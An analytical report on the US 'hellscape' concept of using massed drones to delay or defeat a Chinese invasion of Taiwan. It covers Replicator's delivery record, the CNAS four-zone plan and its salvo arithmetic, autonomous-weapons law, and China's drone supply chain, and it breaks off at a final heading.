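# The Taiwan Strait "hellscape": massed drones against a Chinese invasion

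## Paparo's proposal and the Replicator programme

The Taiwan Strait separates self-governing Taiwan from mainland China, whose government claims the island. The Strait is about 180 kilometres wide according to the Taipei Times, though other sources give a slightly lower figure, and a transport ship making 15 knots would need six or seven hours to cross it. "Hellscape" is the US military's name for a plan to delay or defeat a Chinese invasion fleet by filling the Strait and the air above it with large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater craft. These would be steered remotely by operators or by their own software. Most would be cheap, and many would not return.

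That fleet would belong to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and its job would be hard even without drones. The PLA would have to load troops and vehicles in mainland ports, carry them across the strait, land them on a defended coast, and then make repeated crossings to supply them with fuel, food and ammunition. Aviation Week's *Invade Taiwan?* describes an invasion with dozens or even hundreds of large ships, which would be exposed from the time they load until the troops disembark.

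American help would have to come from much farther away. The US has forces on Okinawa, some 600 kilometres from Taiwan and well within range of Chinese missiles. Guam is about 2,700 kilometres away and Hawaii about 8,000, so a ship sailing from Pearl Harbor at 20 knots would need roughly nine days to arrive. The US government officially declines to say whether it would fight for Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity.

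US officials say that Xi Jinping, China's leader, wants the PLA to be capable of invading by 2027. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, uses 2027 as a planning benchmark but warns against treating it as the most likely year for a war. American planners aim for denial, which means deterring an attack by making it likely to fail rather than by threatening punishment afterwards.

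### What Paparo said and what he kept back

Admiral Samuel Paparo took over US Indo-Pacific Command, which would run such a war, in May 2024. A few weeks later, at a defence conference in Singapore, he told the Washington Post columnist Josh Rogin, "I want to turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned hellscape." His aim was to make life for the PLA "utterly miserable for a month" and gain time "for the rest of everything". The Washington Times (2024) also quotes him as warning that China wants "a short, sharp war" that ends before the rest of the world can organise itself.

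The familiar picture of thousands of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft launched as soon as the fleet moves comes from Rogin's account of the plan. Paparo's quoted words don't specify a number, a type of craft or a launch site. He spoke of "a number of classified capabilities", added "I can't tell you what's in it", and insisted that it was "real" and "deliverable". The public therefore knows that the plan is meant to gain time, that it would last a month and that it would begin when the fleet sails. Much of the detail published since is informed guesswork by the trade press, and Naval News' *Breaking Down the U.S. Navy’s ‘Hellscape’ in Detail* acknowledges that the specifics remain secret.

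Paparo's claim is modest despite the lurid name. He promised that drones would delay an invasion, not that they would defeat it. "The rest of everything" means the ships, aircraft and troops that would have to arrive during that month and do the rest of the fighting.

Paparo's predecessor, Admiral John Aquilino, used the word in public before him, although many accounts treat the idea as Paparo's own. At a defence-industry conference in Washington on 28 August 2023, Aquilino said, "There is a term, 'Hellscape,' that we use." *Crossing a Hellscape*, Ian Easton's note for the US Naval War College (Easton, 2026), also dates the command's first use of the term to that month. Naval News credits Aquilino with coining it, though "that we use" suggests that his staff already had it. Aviation Week reported that the command had been developing the concept in secret for several years. Paparo added the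 one-month duration and the purpose.

Aquilino also gave a benchmark of "1,000 targets for 24 hours". Responsible Statecraft's *US military promises 'hellscape' of drone swarming in future China war* (2023) took this to mean deploying a thousand drones in a day. But Aquilino specified targets, and hitting 1,000 targets is harder than deploying 1,000 drones, since some drones will miss and the enemy will shoot others down.

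Paparo spoke about drones again in May 2026, at an Army conference in Hawaii. According to Defense One's *Even as drones usher in an era of ‘cheap kill’* (2026), he argued that small uncrewed systems make "cheap kill, at scale" more probable and make assaults, including amphibious ones, "much more costly than is in our formal doctrine". He also called these systems a commodity, meaning that "everybody has it". This qualifies his argument, because the PLA has them too. General Xavier Brunson, who commands US forces in Korea, went further at the same event, saying that people who take "drones, drones, drones" as the lesson of Ukraine understand the war only superficially.

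### Why numbers might work

A warship's radars and launchers can handle only a limited number of attackers at once, and its crew can't easily replenish its fixed stock of interceptor missiles at sea. Saturation means sending more weapons at once than the defender can engage, or more than it has interceptors for. A salvo, a group of weapons launched to arrive together or in quick succession, can overload the radars and launchers, and repeated waves can use up the interceptors. Naval News expects this to be much of what one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves by hitting their target, will do, because a cheap drone that draws an expensive missile is useful even if it never reaches the ship.

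This approach makes sense only if the side launching the drones can bear to lose them, which is why the Pentagon calls them "attritable". The host of a Brookings (2025) event on the subject explained the word as meaning that you could afford to lose them. A drone can be attritable without being clever. Many drones launched together are a mass, and they become a swarm only when they coordinate, for instance by dividing up the targets so that forty of them don't all dive at the same ship.

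The drones need communication links to coordinate, and the PLA would jam them. According to an Economist article published in Spanish by Infobae as *China se enfrentaría a un “paisaje infernal” en una guerra por Taiwán* (2026), planners want drones that lose contact to continue on their own. They would navigate by their own motion sensors, recognise ships from images, and use onboard artificial intelligence to rank targets and dodge defences. The Belfer Center study is much less optimistic about timing. It estimates that fully autonomous weapons with the range and independence needed for Taiwan are at least five years from fielding, which points to about 2030, since its chronology stops in December 2024. Until then the drones depend on links that an enemy can attack. According to the study, better jamming and other counter-drone methods had already made uncrewed systems less effective in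 Ukraine from late summer 2024.

Getting thousands of small craft to the right place is also a problem. Some of the boats fit in a standard shipping container, which a cargo aircraft can carry, and Naval News imagines launches from submarines, ships, aircraft and trucks on islands. These plans assume days or weeks of warning. The Belfer Center study makes the same assumption and concedes that without it the US would have little ability to deploy such weapons in the region. The hellscape is meant to counter an invasion, but the study considers a blockade China's most likely strategy. It doubts that Washington would use fully autonomous weapons against a blockade, except for missions such as gathering intelligence or laying smart mines.

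American and Taiwanese commanders have nonetheless grown more confident. According to The Economist, US strategists long assumed that an attacker needs three times the defender's firepower, but after Ukraine and the recent fighting in the Middle East they now put the figure at twenty or thirty times. The article doesn't give a basis for the new estimate, so it is better evidence of the strategists' confidence than of Taiwan's chances of repelling an invasion.

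### Replicator, from promise to delivery

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, the programme that was to supply the drones, on the same day and at the same conference that Aquilino said "hellscape". It was to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, by August 2025 at the latest. Hicks argued that China's great advantage was mass (more ships, more missiles, more people), and that the US would answer with mass that was "harder to plan for, harder to hit and harder to beat". She gave the job to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. At first she asked for no new money, but some months later she put the cost at $1 billion over two fiscal years. The Washington Times (2025), which interviewed a dozen officials and industry figures, reported that the programme's planners had worked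 out its military goals directly with Indo-Pacific Command.

The Pentagon unveiled a first batch of systems in May 2024. The best known is the Switchblade 600, a one-way attack drone that soldiers fire from a tube. According to FLYING's *DOD Confirms First Batch of Replicator Drone Deliveries*, deliveries began the same month, though Hicks didn't disclose which systems had arrived, how many, or who had received them. In November 2024 the Pentagon added two small Army drones, Anduril's Ghost-X and Performance Drone Works' C-100, along with other air and maritime craft and software that lets different makes of drone work together. Between those announcements, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin announced Replicator 2, which was for defence against enemy drones and so added no drones to the hellscape.

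In December 2024 DIU's deputy director, Aditi Kumar, said "we're in good shape" to provide multiple thousands of drones by the July deadline, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*. *US Navy confirms drone ‘hellscape’ for use against PLA in Taiwan Strait* (Choi, 2025) reported that DIU's maritime director repeated the assurance a month later.

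In August 2025, T.S. Allen, who had run the drone half of Replicator until early that summer, said his team had put hundreds of drones into the hands of troops. Thousands more were on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line" (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). Contracts are a fair measure of whether a purchasing office did its job. But Hicks had promised to field thousands of drones, and those still being built can't delay an invasion, so the programme missed the target she set.

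It is hard to say how far Replicator fell short, because the Pentagon kept the exact target secret, even from some executives whose companies held Replicator contracts, and has published no tally of deliveries. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) cites several current and former officials who put the number delivered in the "hundreds". It also quotes the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, on lawmakers' difficulty in getting any information about the programme.

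Sources explain the shortfall differently. Industry sources told The Washington Times that the ordinary purchasing system couldn't get from contract to delivery in the time allowed, or that DIU had favoured young firms with little more than prototypes. One former official blamed the incoming Trump administration for treating Replicator as a Biden project. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Responsible Statecraft, reported that some systems were unreliable, that some had existed only as concepts when the Pentagon chose them, and that the Pentagon struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones in an attack. The software problem matters more to the hellscape than the missing airframes, because several thousand drones could not attack in coordination without such software.

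In 2025 the Pentagon broke the programme up. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved the counter-drone half to a new Army-led body, Joint Interagency Task Force 401. The drones went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new organisation inside US Special Operations Command. In a statement to The Washington Times (2025), the Pentagon described Replicator as one of many cases in which the department had to "go around the existing system".

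### The money and the 200,000 drones

DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for as much as $54.6 billion, which DefenseScoop (2026) calculated as an increase of more than 24,000 per cent. An official told Task & Purpose that the request combined procurement, training, maintenance and support for uncrewed systems across the whole department, so the money was not all for new drones.

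Congress's spending bills have since left out most of that money. It depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bare Senate majority pass budget measures, as Breaking Defense (2026) explained in April. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) lists DAWG first among the biggest losers. The House Appropriations Committee's bill includes $1 billion for the group, which is less than 2 per cent of the request but more than four times what DAWG had the year before. The Senate's draft, which Lawrence (2026) dates to November 2026 in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, adds $3 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* explains the addition as a way to build drone work into the regular budget. Defense Daily reports that Senator Mitch McConnell, a senior Republican appropriator, thinks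 it "safe to conclude" that no further reconciliation bill is coming.

The purchases that have gone ahead are part of a separate effort, the Drone Dominance Program, which the Pentagon launched in late 2025 with about $1 billion. It buys small armed drones in four rounds, each after a competition called a Gauntlet. Its target has shrunk. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* gave the target as roughly 340,000 drones over two years, at a price falling from $5,000 to $2,300 apiece. In March 2026 the programme's senior adviser told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that it intended to buy over 200,000 by January 2028. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, now expects the price to fall only to about $3,000.

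Twenty-five companies competed in the first round, at Fort Benning in Georgia, and eleven won orders, with five months to deliver. The Department of War says it ordered 30,000 drones, but the programme's own tracker showed 22,320 ordered and 13,440 delivered on 25 August 2026, after the five months were up, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Only Neros Technologies had filled its order by early July, with 2,400 drones, and the programme rewarded it with an order for 2,000 more. A shortage of parts made outside China was largely responsible for the other companies' delays. Still, 13,000 drones in half a year is far more than Replicator is known to have managed in two years, and the Pentagon publishes the count. The first round did not test the drones against jamming and the loss of GPS, which a war with China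 would guarantee. Those conditions enter the tests only in the second round (DroneXL, 2026).

### Which of these could hurt a ship

Very few of the drones that the Pentagon has bought in bulk could do much in the middle of the Strait. The Drone Dominance models are mostly small quadcopters that a pilot flies through an onboard camera. The head of Performance Drone Works talks of hitting a target 20 miles (about 32 kilometres) away with such a drone, which is less than a fifth of the crossing. Its warhead weighs a few kilograms at most. It could wreck a radar or set fire to vehicles on an open deck, and with luck it could achieve a mission kill, which leaves a ship afloat but unable to do its job without major repair. It won't sink a large transport. Landing craft nearing the beach are much better targets, but the drones would have to be launched from Taiwan, and the Pentagon is buying them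 for American combat units.

The Switchblade 600 is somewhat more capable, with a range of around 40 kilometres and a warhead built to destroy tanks. It too would have to be carried part of the way to its target. The Marine Corps has shown one way to do this by mounting a similar weapon, the Hero-120, on an uncrewed patrol boat. The Ghost-X and C-100 are company-level Army drones that, over the Strait, would be best suited to looking for targets near the shore.

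Explosive boats can carry a heavy charge over a long distance and set it off at a ship's waterline, flooding the hull. Ukraine has damaged Russia's Black Sea fleet with them. Bryan Clark, a former submariner at the Hudson Institute, told Aviation Week in 2023 that he expected the hellscape to consist mostly of surface craft. US forces tested drone boats of the Ukrainian kind in the Philippines in April 2026, but there are no public figures for how many they own or for Replicator's maritime craft. The 200,000 figure quoted in discussions of the Strait does not count these boats, although they are the part of the arsenal that could best stop a ship.

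Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who worked on drone policy in the Biden Pentagon, told The Economist in September 2026 that most US uncrewed systems are still experimental and few have reached mass production. The delivery record supports him, except on small quadcopters. The Economist's report, summarised in Chinese in yam News' *《經濟學人》揭台海「地獄景象」3缺口* (2026), adds that some systems designed with Taiwan in mind have already gone to the fighting in the Middle East.

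### Does announcing it help?

A month after Paparo's interview, Demri Greggo of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, argued that publicising the plan was a mistake. In *Does the Hellscape strategy undermine U.S. strategic ambiguity regarding Taiwan?*, Greggo (2024) wrote that the publicity weakens ambiguity by signalling to Beijing that Washington may intend to fight. It may also encourage China to invade sooner, because if China could be ready by 2027, its leaders would have little reason to wait for the US to finish building the defences meant to stop them.

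The complaint about ambiguity looks the weaker of the two. Ambiguity concerns whether a president would send forces, and Paparo was describing what the forces could do if sent. After two years of publicity, it is still unclear whether the president would send them. On a visit to Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump questioned the sense of fighting so far from home and said he would use arms sales to Taiwan as a bargaining chip. By September he was holding up a $14 billion package. American officials still promote the idea, and in July a US diplomat publicly called for a "hornet's nest" of drones on Taiwan (Blanchard, 2026, *Taiwan needs a ‘hornet’s nest’ of drones to deter conflict*).

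Supporters have a good reply on the general point, which is that a deterrent has to be known. A secret defence might defeat an invasion, but it can't talk anyone out of launching one. Hicks wanted China's leaders to wake up each morning, consider the risks and conclude that "today is not the day", and they can only weigh a risk they have heard of. Paparo's habit of advertising the purpose while hiding the contents fits this well enough. (Some Chinese analysts do see the hellscape as partly a psychological ploy.)

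Greggo's worry about timing is harder to answer, and Replicator's record has strengthened it. Hicks and Aquilino gave Beijing notice in August 2023. Two years later the Pentagon had only hundreds of drones, and three years later it had a growing stock of quadcopters that can't reach most of the Strait. Warning an opponent before building the weapons is a mistake if the opponent is in a hurry. The American and Taiwanese commanders still working on the plan think China isn't, and that an attack before the end of the decade is unlikely.

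## A four-zone plan for Taiwan, and what a salvo would hit

Paparo's hellscape relies on American drones, which would have to reach the Strait from bases outside Taiwan. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a version in which Taiwan's own forces would do the fighting. It makes this change because a drone launched from Okinawa or Guam has to travel much farther than one launched from a Taiwanese beach, and longer-range drones cost more. The US would therefore get fewer drones for the same budget, and a hellscape depends on having a lot of them.

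Pettyjohn and Campbell also want a defence that works if the United States stays out. CNAS's *Embracing a Hellscape Strategy to Defend Taiwan* (2026), a short summary of the plan, calls it "a strategy for victory" that doesn't rely on US forces. That is a much larger claim than Paparo's promise of a month's delay, because it requires Taiwan to be able to defeat the landing by itself.

### From porcupine to hellscape

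American analysts have been giving Taiwan similar advice since 2008, when William Murray, a professor at the US Naval War College, proposed a "porcupine strategy". Taiwan would buy many small, mobile weapons and hide them, instead of buying large, expensive ones that China could easily find and destroy with missiles. In 2009 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, set out a defence in "four rings". Long-range missiles would thin the fleet, minefields would slow the surviving ships, short-range missiles would hit landing craft near the beach, and troops would attack whatever came ashore. According to DefenceTalk, RAND concluded that a "reasonably robust" defence of this kind should be possible.

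Admiral Lee Hsi-min, then Taiwan's chief of the general staff, moved official strategy in this direction in 2017. The military would aim to foil an invasion rather than destroy the whole invading force. But most of the money still went to large weapons. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an $8.1 billion purchase of 66 F-16 fighters and a $16 billion programme for eight submarines. Even the weapons favoured under the porcupine strategy are expensive in bulk, since a Harpoon anti-ship missile costs about $1.4 million. The CNAS plan keeps RAND's rings and adds tens of thousands of cheap drones. *Hellscape Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), a follow-up essay, urges Taiwan to buy hundreds of thousands.

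### The four zones

Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to open the war with jamming, cyberattacks and thousands of air and missile strikes. They don't want Taiwan to spend much trying to stop this barrage. Taiwan's launch crews would hide, keep moving and wait for the invasion fleet to sail.

The first zone runs from 80 to 40 kilometres off Taiwan's coast, where the fleet would mass beyond the cover of most of China's land-based air defences. Underwater drones would strike first, either with light torpedoes or by exploding against the hulls. Taiwan would then send explosive boats with charges of at least 180 kilograms, one-way aerial attack drones, decoys and a few cruise missiles. The boats might sink a large warship; the aerial drones, with warheads of 50 to 100 kilograms, probably wouldn't, but they could wreck its electronics and leave it unable to carry out its mission. These attacks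 should use up the fleet's interceptors and ruin its timetable. Early hits matter most because each transport has to make several crossings and will miss some if it spends even a few days out of action.

Between 40 and 5 kilometres from shore, the big amphibious ships would stop and release landing craft, hovercraft and helicopters, which have far weaker defences. Drones would lay mines in their path, and lay more wherever the PLA cleared a lane. Landing craft crossing a minefield move slowly and predictably, and Taiwan would attack them with 15 to 20 one-way drones at a time, from several directions. A crew that swerves to avoid the drones may hit a mine. Pettyjohn and Campbell propose keeping Chinese aircraft at a distance with missiles like Iran's 358, which circle an area until an aircraft comes within range but are too slow to catch a fighter.

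Taiwan would have to develop much of the equipment for this zone, including the circling missiles. Its present sea mines weigh 600 to 1,000 kilograms each, too heavy for most drones to carry, so it needs new ones of 50 to 100 kilograms.

In the last 5 kilometres the defenders can see their targets, so they no longer need GPS or satellite links. Few beaches suit a large landing, and the landing craft would have to come in waves of about 20. At 15 knots the run to shore takes nearly 11 minutes, although a hovercraft at 60 knots would need less than three. Soldiers hidden in buildings and pickup trucks would fly small drones into the craft and fire rockets and short-range missiles at them.

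The craft have to stop on the beach to unload. Taiwan would aim its heavier short-range weapons at the craft themselves, since a wreck blocks the beach and can't go back for another load. Mines would close the exits, and small drones would attack the soldiers trying to clear the mines. Pettyjohn and Campbell advise against shelling the beach with artillery, because the shells might clear the mines.

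### Ten ships from 150 weapons

The two authors quantify only one attack, an outer-zone raid by 100 one-way drones and 50 Harpoons. The drones would resemble the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136. In an endnote they adapt a method from RAND's 2009 study, multiplying the number of weapons by four probabilities.

| | 100 drones | 50 cruise missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon works (reliability) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
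| It gets past the defences and hits a ship (penetration) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The ship is a new target | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The hit disables or sinks the ship | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Ships damaged | 2.5 | about 7.8 |

Of the 100 drones, 50 would work and 25 would hit a ship. Half of those would hit a ship that another weapon had already struck, so the drones would hit only 12 or 13 additional ships. They would disable a fifth of these, or 2.5 ships (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 100). The same calculation for the 50 missiles gives about 7.9 ships (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 50). Together, the drones and missiles would disable about ten ships.

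China has more than 140 major surface combatants, so ten ships would equal about 7 per cent of that force, before counting any transports. At that rate, Taiwan would need 13 or 14 such raids, with roughly 1,350 drones and 675 cruise missiles in total, to damage 140 ships. Some of the ten ships hit in each raid would also be much less important, because the PLA would surround its transports with militia boats carrying radar reflectors to draw fire. Pettyjohn and Campbell acknowledge that one raid would remove only a small fraction of the fleet and call for larger salvos or repeated waves.

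The missiles do three-quarters of the damage with a third of the weapons, so on these figures one missile does about as much damage as six drones. Damaging ten ships with drones alone would take about 400 of them. Drones would still be the cheaper way to damage a ship if each cost less than about $220,000, and most estimates of a Geran's price are far lower.

But the four probabilities in what the authors call a "basic calculation" are assumptions. Because the formula multiplies them, an error in any one changes the result by the same proportion. If a quarter of the weapons got past the defences instead of half, the raid would damage about five ships. Half looks high for the drones in particular, because it gives a slow propeller aircraft the same chance as a cruise missile, and Pettyjohn and Campbell themselves report that one type of $15,000 interceptor has shot down thousands of Gerans.

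The formula also leaves out saturation, which is the reason for launching a salvo. It is linear, so 200 drones do exactly twice the damage of 100, whether they arrive together or over a week. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that a group of ships can stop 54 drones in one attack. Of 100 drones, 46 get through. Of 200 drones, 146 get through, more than three times as many, while a raid of 50 achieves nothing. The CNAS estimate could therefore be too low for a very large raid and much too high for a small one. But as more weapons get through, more of them will hit ships that others have already hit.

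Pettyjohn and Campbell argue in their main text that drones and missiles would do better together, because the first wave leaves the defenders out of position for the next. Their calculation omits this benefit, since it adds up two separate attacks.

### Attacking any ship

To hit a particular destroyer 80 kilometres away, a Taiwanese crew would have to track it continuously and pass its position to a weapon in flight. Pettyjohn and Campbell don't think Taiwan can count on doing this under Chinese jamming. Their plan needs only the fleet's rough position, speed and heading, which balloons or small underwater drones could report in short bursts. Crews would then send weapons to a "kill box", a defined area of sea, where each would use its own sensors to find and attack any ship there. Pettyjohn and Campbell accept that many weapons would be wasted on the wrong ships.

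This crude rule makes the weapons easier to build. A drone that attacks any ship doesn't have to tell a destroyer from a trawler, so Taiwan might not have to wait for the more capable autonomous weapons that the Belfer Center study forecast for around 2030. (The study's summary calls fully autonomous weapons "necessary" to the US defence of Taiwan where communication is impossible.) Most of Ukraine's self-guiding drones use cameras and image-recognition software, and the more sophisticated ones use the terrain to orient themselves, but Pettyjohn and Campbell doubt that this would work over water, which has no landmarks. They think the drones would also need a small radar to home in on ships, which would raise their price.

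A radar that locks on to any ship would lock on to neutral ones too. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. A civilian ferry carrying Chinese tanks is a military target, but on radar it may look much like a passing freighter or fishing boat that isn't one. The Strait is a busy shipping route, though days of bombardment would probably drive most merchant ships away before the fleet sailed. Taiwan could warn the rest to leave, but a warning alone doesn't make a neutral ship a lawful target. Pettyjohn and Campbell don't discuss this problem in the body of their report. Some of their underwater drones could be more selective by comparing a ship's sound or magnetic field with a stored pattern.

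Once jamming cut the links, nobody could recall the weapons, so people would control them mainly through decisions made before launch, such as where to draw the box and how long the weapons should search it for targets.

American policy doesn't rule this out. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review many new types. A commander who has chosen the area and time could claim to have exercised that judgment, though the claim would be much weaker in a crowded sea. The directive applies to US forces but not to Taiwan's.

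No treaty deals specifically with such weapons, and none is close. UN talks in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate one after Russia blocked formal negotiations, as Stanciuc reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Talks among 128 countries will continue until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the US.

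### Would Taiwan adopt it?

Wes Hutto, who teaches at the US Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies, calls the plan "creative and brilliant" as an operation. But in a 2026 critique for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that it will fail politically.

Hutto starts with the armed forces. Governments buy fighters and submarines partly to show that they are sovereign states, and Taiwan, which few countries recognise, has more reason than most to want them. He thinks Taiwan would have to build the hellscape at the expense of these weapons. He doubts that its officers would agree unless the US withdrew its protection completely, and by then it might be too late.

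Pettyjohn and Campbell's follow-up essay came out before Hutto's critique but addresses part of it. They expect resistance from the defence ministry and think President Lai Ching-te's government could overcome it. They also argue that drones are cheap enough to leave some money for traditional weapons, which weakens Hutto's assumption that Taiwan must choose between the two. But some Taiwanese officers fear that drones will take money from Patriot missiles, fighters and warships, according to yam News. Taiwan has only half adopted the porcupine strategy in nearly two decades, so Hutto has good reason to expect slow progress.

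Hutto's argument about divided politics is less convincing. He says Lai's Democratic Progressive Party, which holds the presidency, and the Kuomintang, which controls the legislature, disagree even about whether Beijing is a real threat. But that hasn't stopped Taiwan from funding drones. In August 2026 the legislature passed a law requiring six years of spending on uncrewed vehicles.

Public will is harder to judge. If Chinese troops broke out of the beachhead, Hutto expects Taiwan's last defence to be an insurgency in Taipei and the mountains. He cites 2024 survey research in which people who didn't trust the military were less willing to fight, especially if they expected no American troops. Hutto worries that a drone-based force planning to fight alone would damage public confidence, although he admits that the survey doesn't prove it. Confidence might rise if people came to believe the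 drones worked. Hutto also fears that so much preparation would militarise a society that still remembers martial law. Pettyjohn and Campbell complain that Taiwan has failed to mobilise its people against the threat, but they don't explain how a government would win their consent.

Hutto's remedy is a clear American commitment to defend Taiwan. That is exactly what Pettyjohn and Campbell were trying to do without.

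### How far Ukraine is a guide

Pettyjohn and Campbell say that Ukraine has shown that cheap drones work "in practice". They have a strong case on land, where drones have caused attackers extremely heavy losses, and Ukraine's explosive boats have sunk large Russian warships. But unlike Taiwan, Ukraine can bring in supplies across land borders with friendly countries. Ukraine also had years of fighting to improve its drones and tactics. Taiwan might have only the days before the landing, so Pettyjohn and Campbell want regular "drone labs" where soldiers and engineers can test ideas in peacetime.

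Pettyjohn and Campbell themselves point out that no military has yet attempted a landing against defenders with large numbers of precision-guided weapons, so there is no direct precedent either. Hutto adds that Ukraine's success has meant more than four years of war and enormous destruction. Taiwanese voters would be very unlikely to support a politician who promised them the same.

### Ferries and a blockade

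The plan's chances also depend on how many ships China brings. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that the Chinese navy's amphibious ships could land 19,000 troops in one trip, compared with the 156,000 the Allies landed in Normandy on the first day. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect civilian ships to follow once the PLA holds a beach, since any that came earlier would be easy targets.

Thomas Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, thinks civilian ships could join the first assault. The PLA has practised launching amphibious armoured vehicles straight into the sea from modified ferries, and has also trained with civilian landing craft, which China has in large numbers. If he is right, counting only navy ships would underestimate the first wave. A ferry is easier to disable than a destroyer, and a drone that attacks any ship would attack it too. But ferries would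 also draw some drones away from warships, and damage to ten ships would matter less in a larger fleet.

China could avoid most of the four zones by blockading Taiwan. Its ships could stop merchant traffic from more than 80 kilometres away, and drones that attacked any ship would endanger the freighters Taiwan needed. Pettyjohn and Campbell designed the plan for a large-scale invasion and acknowledge that it doesn't suit lower-level threats. yam News reports that some in Taiwan want to keep enough conventional forces to counter a blockade.

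The authors defend planning for an invasion on the grounds that it is the hardest case. Shugart gives them some indirect support by agreeing with Dennis Blair, a former head of US Pacific Command, that coercion short of invasion is unlikely to get Beijing what it wants. If they are right, a plan that works only against a landing still covers the attack most likely to end Taiwan's self-government.

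### The claim of twenty or thirty to one

In September 2026, The Economist reported the most optimistic figure in the debate, that an attacker needs 20 or 30 times the defender's firepower rather than three times. *美台密推「地獄景象」戰略！《經濟學人》揭中國犯台恐需20倍火力* (周, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the article, attributes this view to only some US strategists. The only support it describes is that cheap drones and precision weapons have helped defenders in recent wars, and it names no study, wargame or calculation.

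The older ratio of three to one is only a rule of thumb. Without an agreed way to count firepower, nobody can tell whether China has already passed twenty to one. The CNAS calculation can't answer that, because it estimates the damage from one raid, not how large a fleet would still succeed. The Economist doesn't treat its ratio as proof that Taiwan would win. Its Spanish text, published by Infobae, says the hellscape would not stop an invasion but would make it more damaging for China and gain time. That matches what Paparo promised, but it is much less than the victory Pettyjohn and Campbell have in mind.

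## China's drone industry and the production race

Every version of the hellscape needs drones in numbers that neither the US nor Taiwan has yet produced. China already builds small drones on that scale, and it makes many of the parts that other countries use to build theirs.

### How DJI came to dominate

The industry's leader is DJI, based in the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen. Frank Wang founded it in 2006 to make flight controllers, the small computers that keep a drone level by adjusting the speed of each motor. In 2013 DJI began selling the Phantom, a quadcopter that a beginner could take out of the box and fly. Shenzhen was already a centre of smartphone manufacturing, and a small drone needs many of the same parts as a phone, including a camera, a lithium battery, motion sensors and radio chips. DJI could buy these cheaply and nearby, designed much of the rest itself, and kept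 cutting its prices. Its main American rival, 3D Robotics, stopped making drones in 2016.

In the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, Ethan Kessler puts DJI's share of the global drone market at roughly 70 per cent. He doesn't say whether he means units or revenue, which could differ a lot because DJI sells both cheap consumer models and expensive crop sprayers. The figure almost certainly excludes military drones, since Ukraine alone makes millions of them a year, so it is best treated as a rough measure of DJI's lead in civilian drones.

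China's total output is harder to estimate. Kessler cites 3.29 million drones registered with China's aviation regulator at the end of 2025, but that figure includes some bought in earlier years and omits exports. China probably makes millions of drones a year.

### Parts, export controls and bans

Small drones are fairly easy to design but much harder to build without Chinese parts. Each propeller needs an electric motor with strong magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal. China makes about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, so a motor built in Europe or the US may still depend on a Chinese magnet. China also makes most of the world's lithium battery cells and dominates the market for the cheap cameras that pilots use to steer attack drones. The main chip in a flight controller often comes from a European or American company, but Chinese factories assemble most of the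 low-cost boards. Even Ukraine, which builds its drones at home, has relied heavily on Chinese parts.

Beijing has used this position. In September 2023 its commerce ministry began requiring export licences for certain drone engines, infrared cameras, lasers and radio equipment. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, a leading American maker of small drones, over sales to Taiwan. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to ration customers to one battery per drone. In April 2025 the ministry extended licensing to several rare earths that help magnets keep their strength when hot.

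The US has been shutting Chinese drones out of its market. The Pentagon lists DJI as a Chinese military company, a label DJI disputes, and a 2023 law restricts federal purchases of Chinese drones. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve radio devices before they go on sale, stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and their main components. The order left previously approved DJI models legal to sell and fly, and the commission later made some exceptions. In August 2026 President Trump issued a proclamation against drone imports under a law that allows tariffs and quotas on national-security grounds (Executive Office of the President, *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components*, 2026).

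These measures have given American drone makers a protected market, but the companies lack enough parts to supply it. According to yam News, non-Chinese components are scarce, and heavy testing requirements slow production further. The shortage has already delayed most of the companies in the Pentagon's first bulk order. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that avoiding Chinese parts raises manufacturing costs in Taiwan too.

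Taiwan also stands to gain from the shortage. Buckley and Chang Chien (2026) report in *Taiwan Building Drones to Repel Any Future Chinese Invasion* that American companies want its motors and optical equipment. An American defence executive told Kessler that Taiwan's best chance was to sell components to foreign drone makers instead of selling finished drones. Such sales would help the US build its share of the hellscape, but they wouldn't by themselves supply Taiwanese troops with drones.

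### From camera drones to weapons

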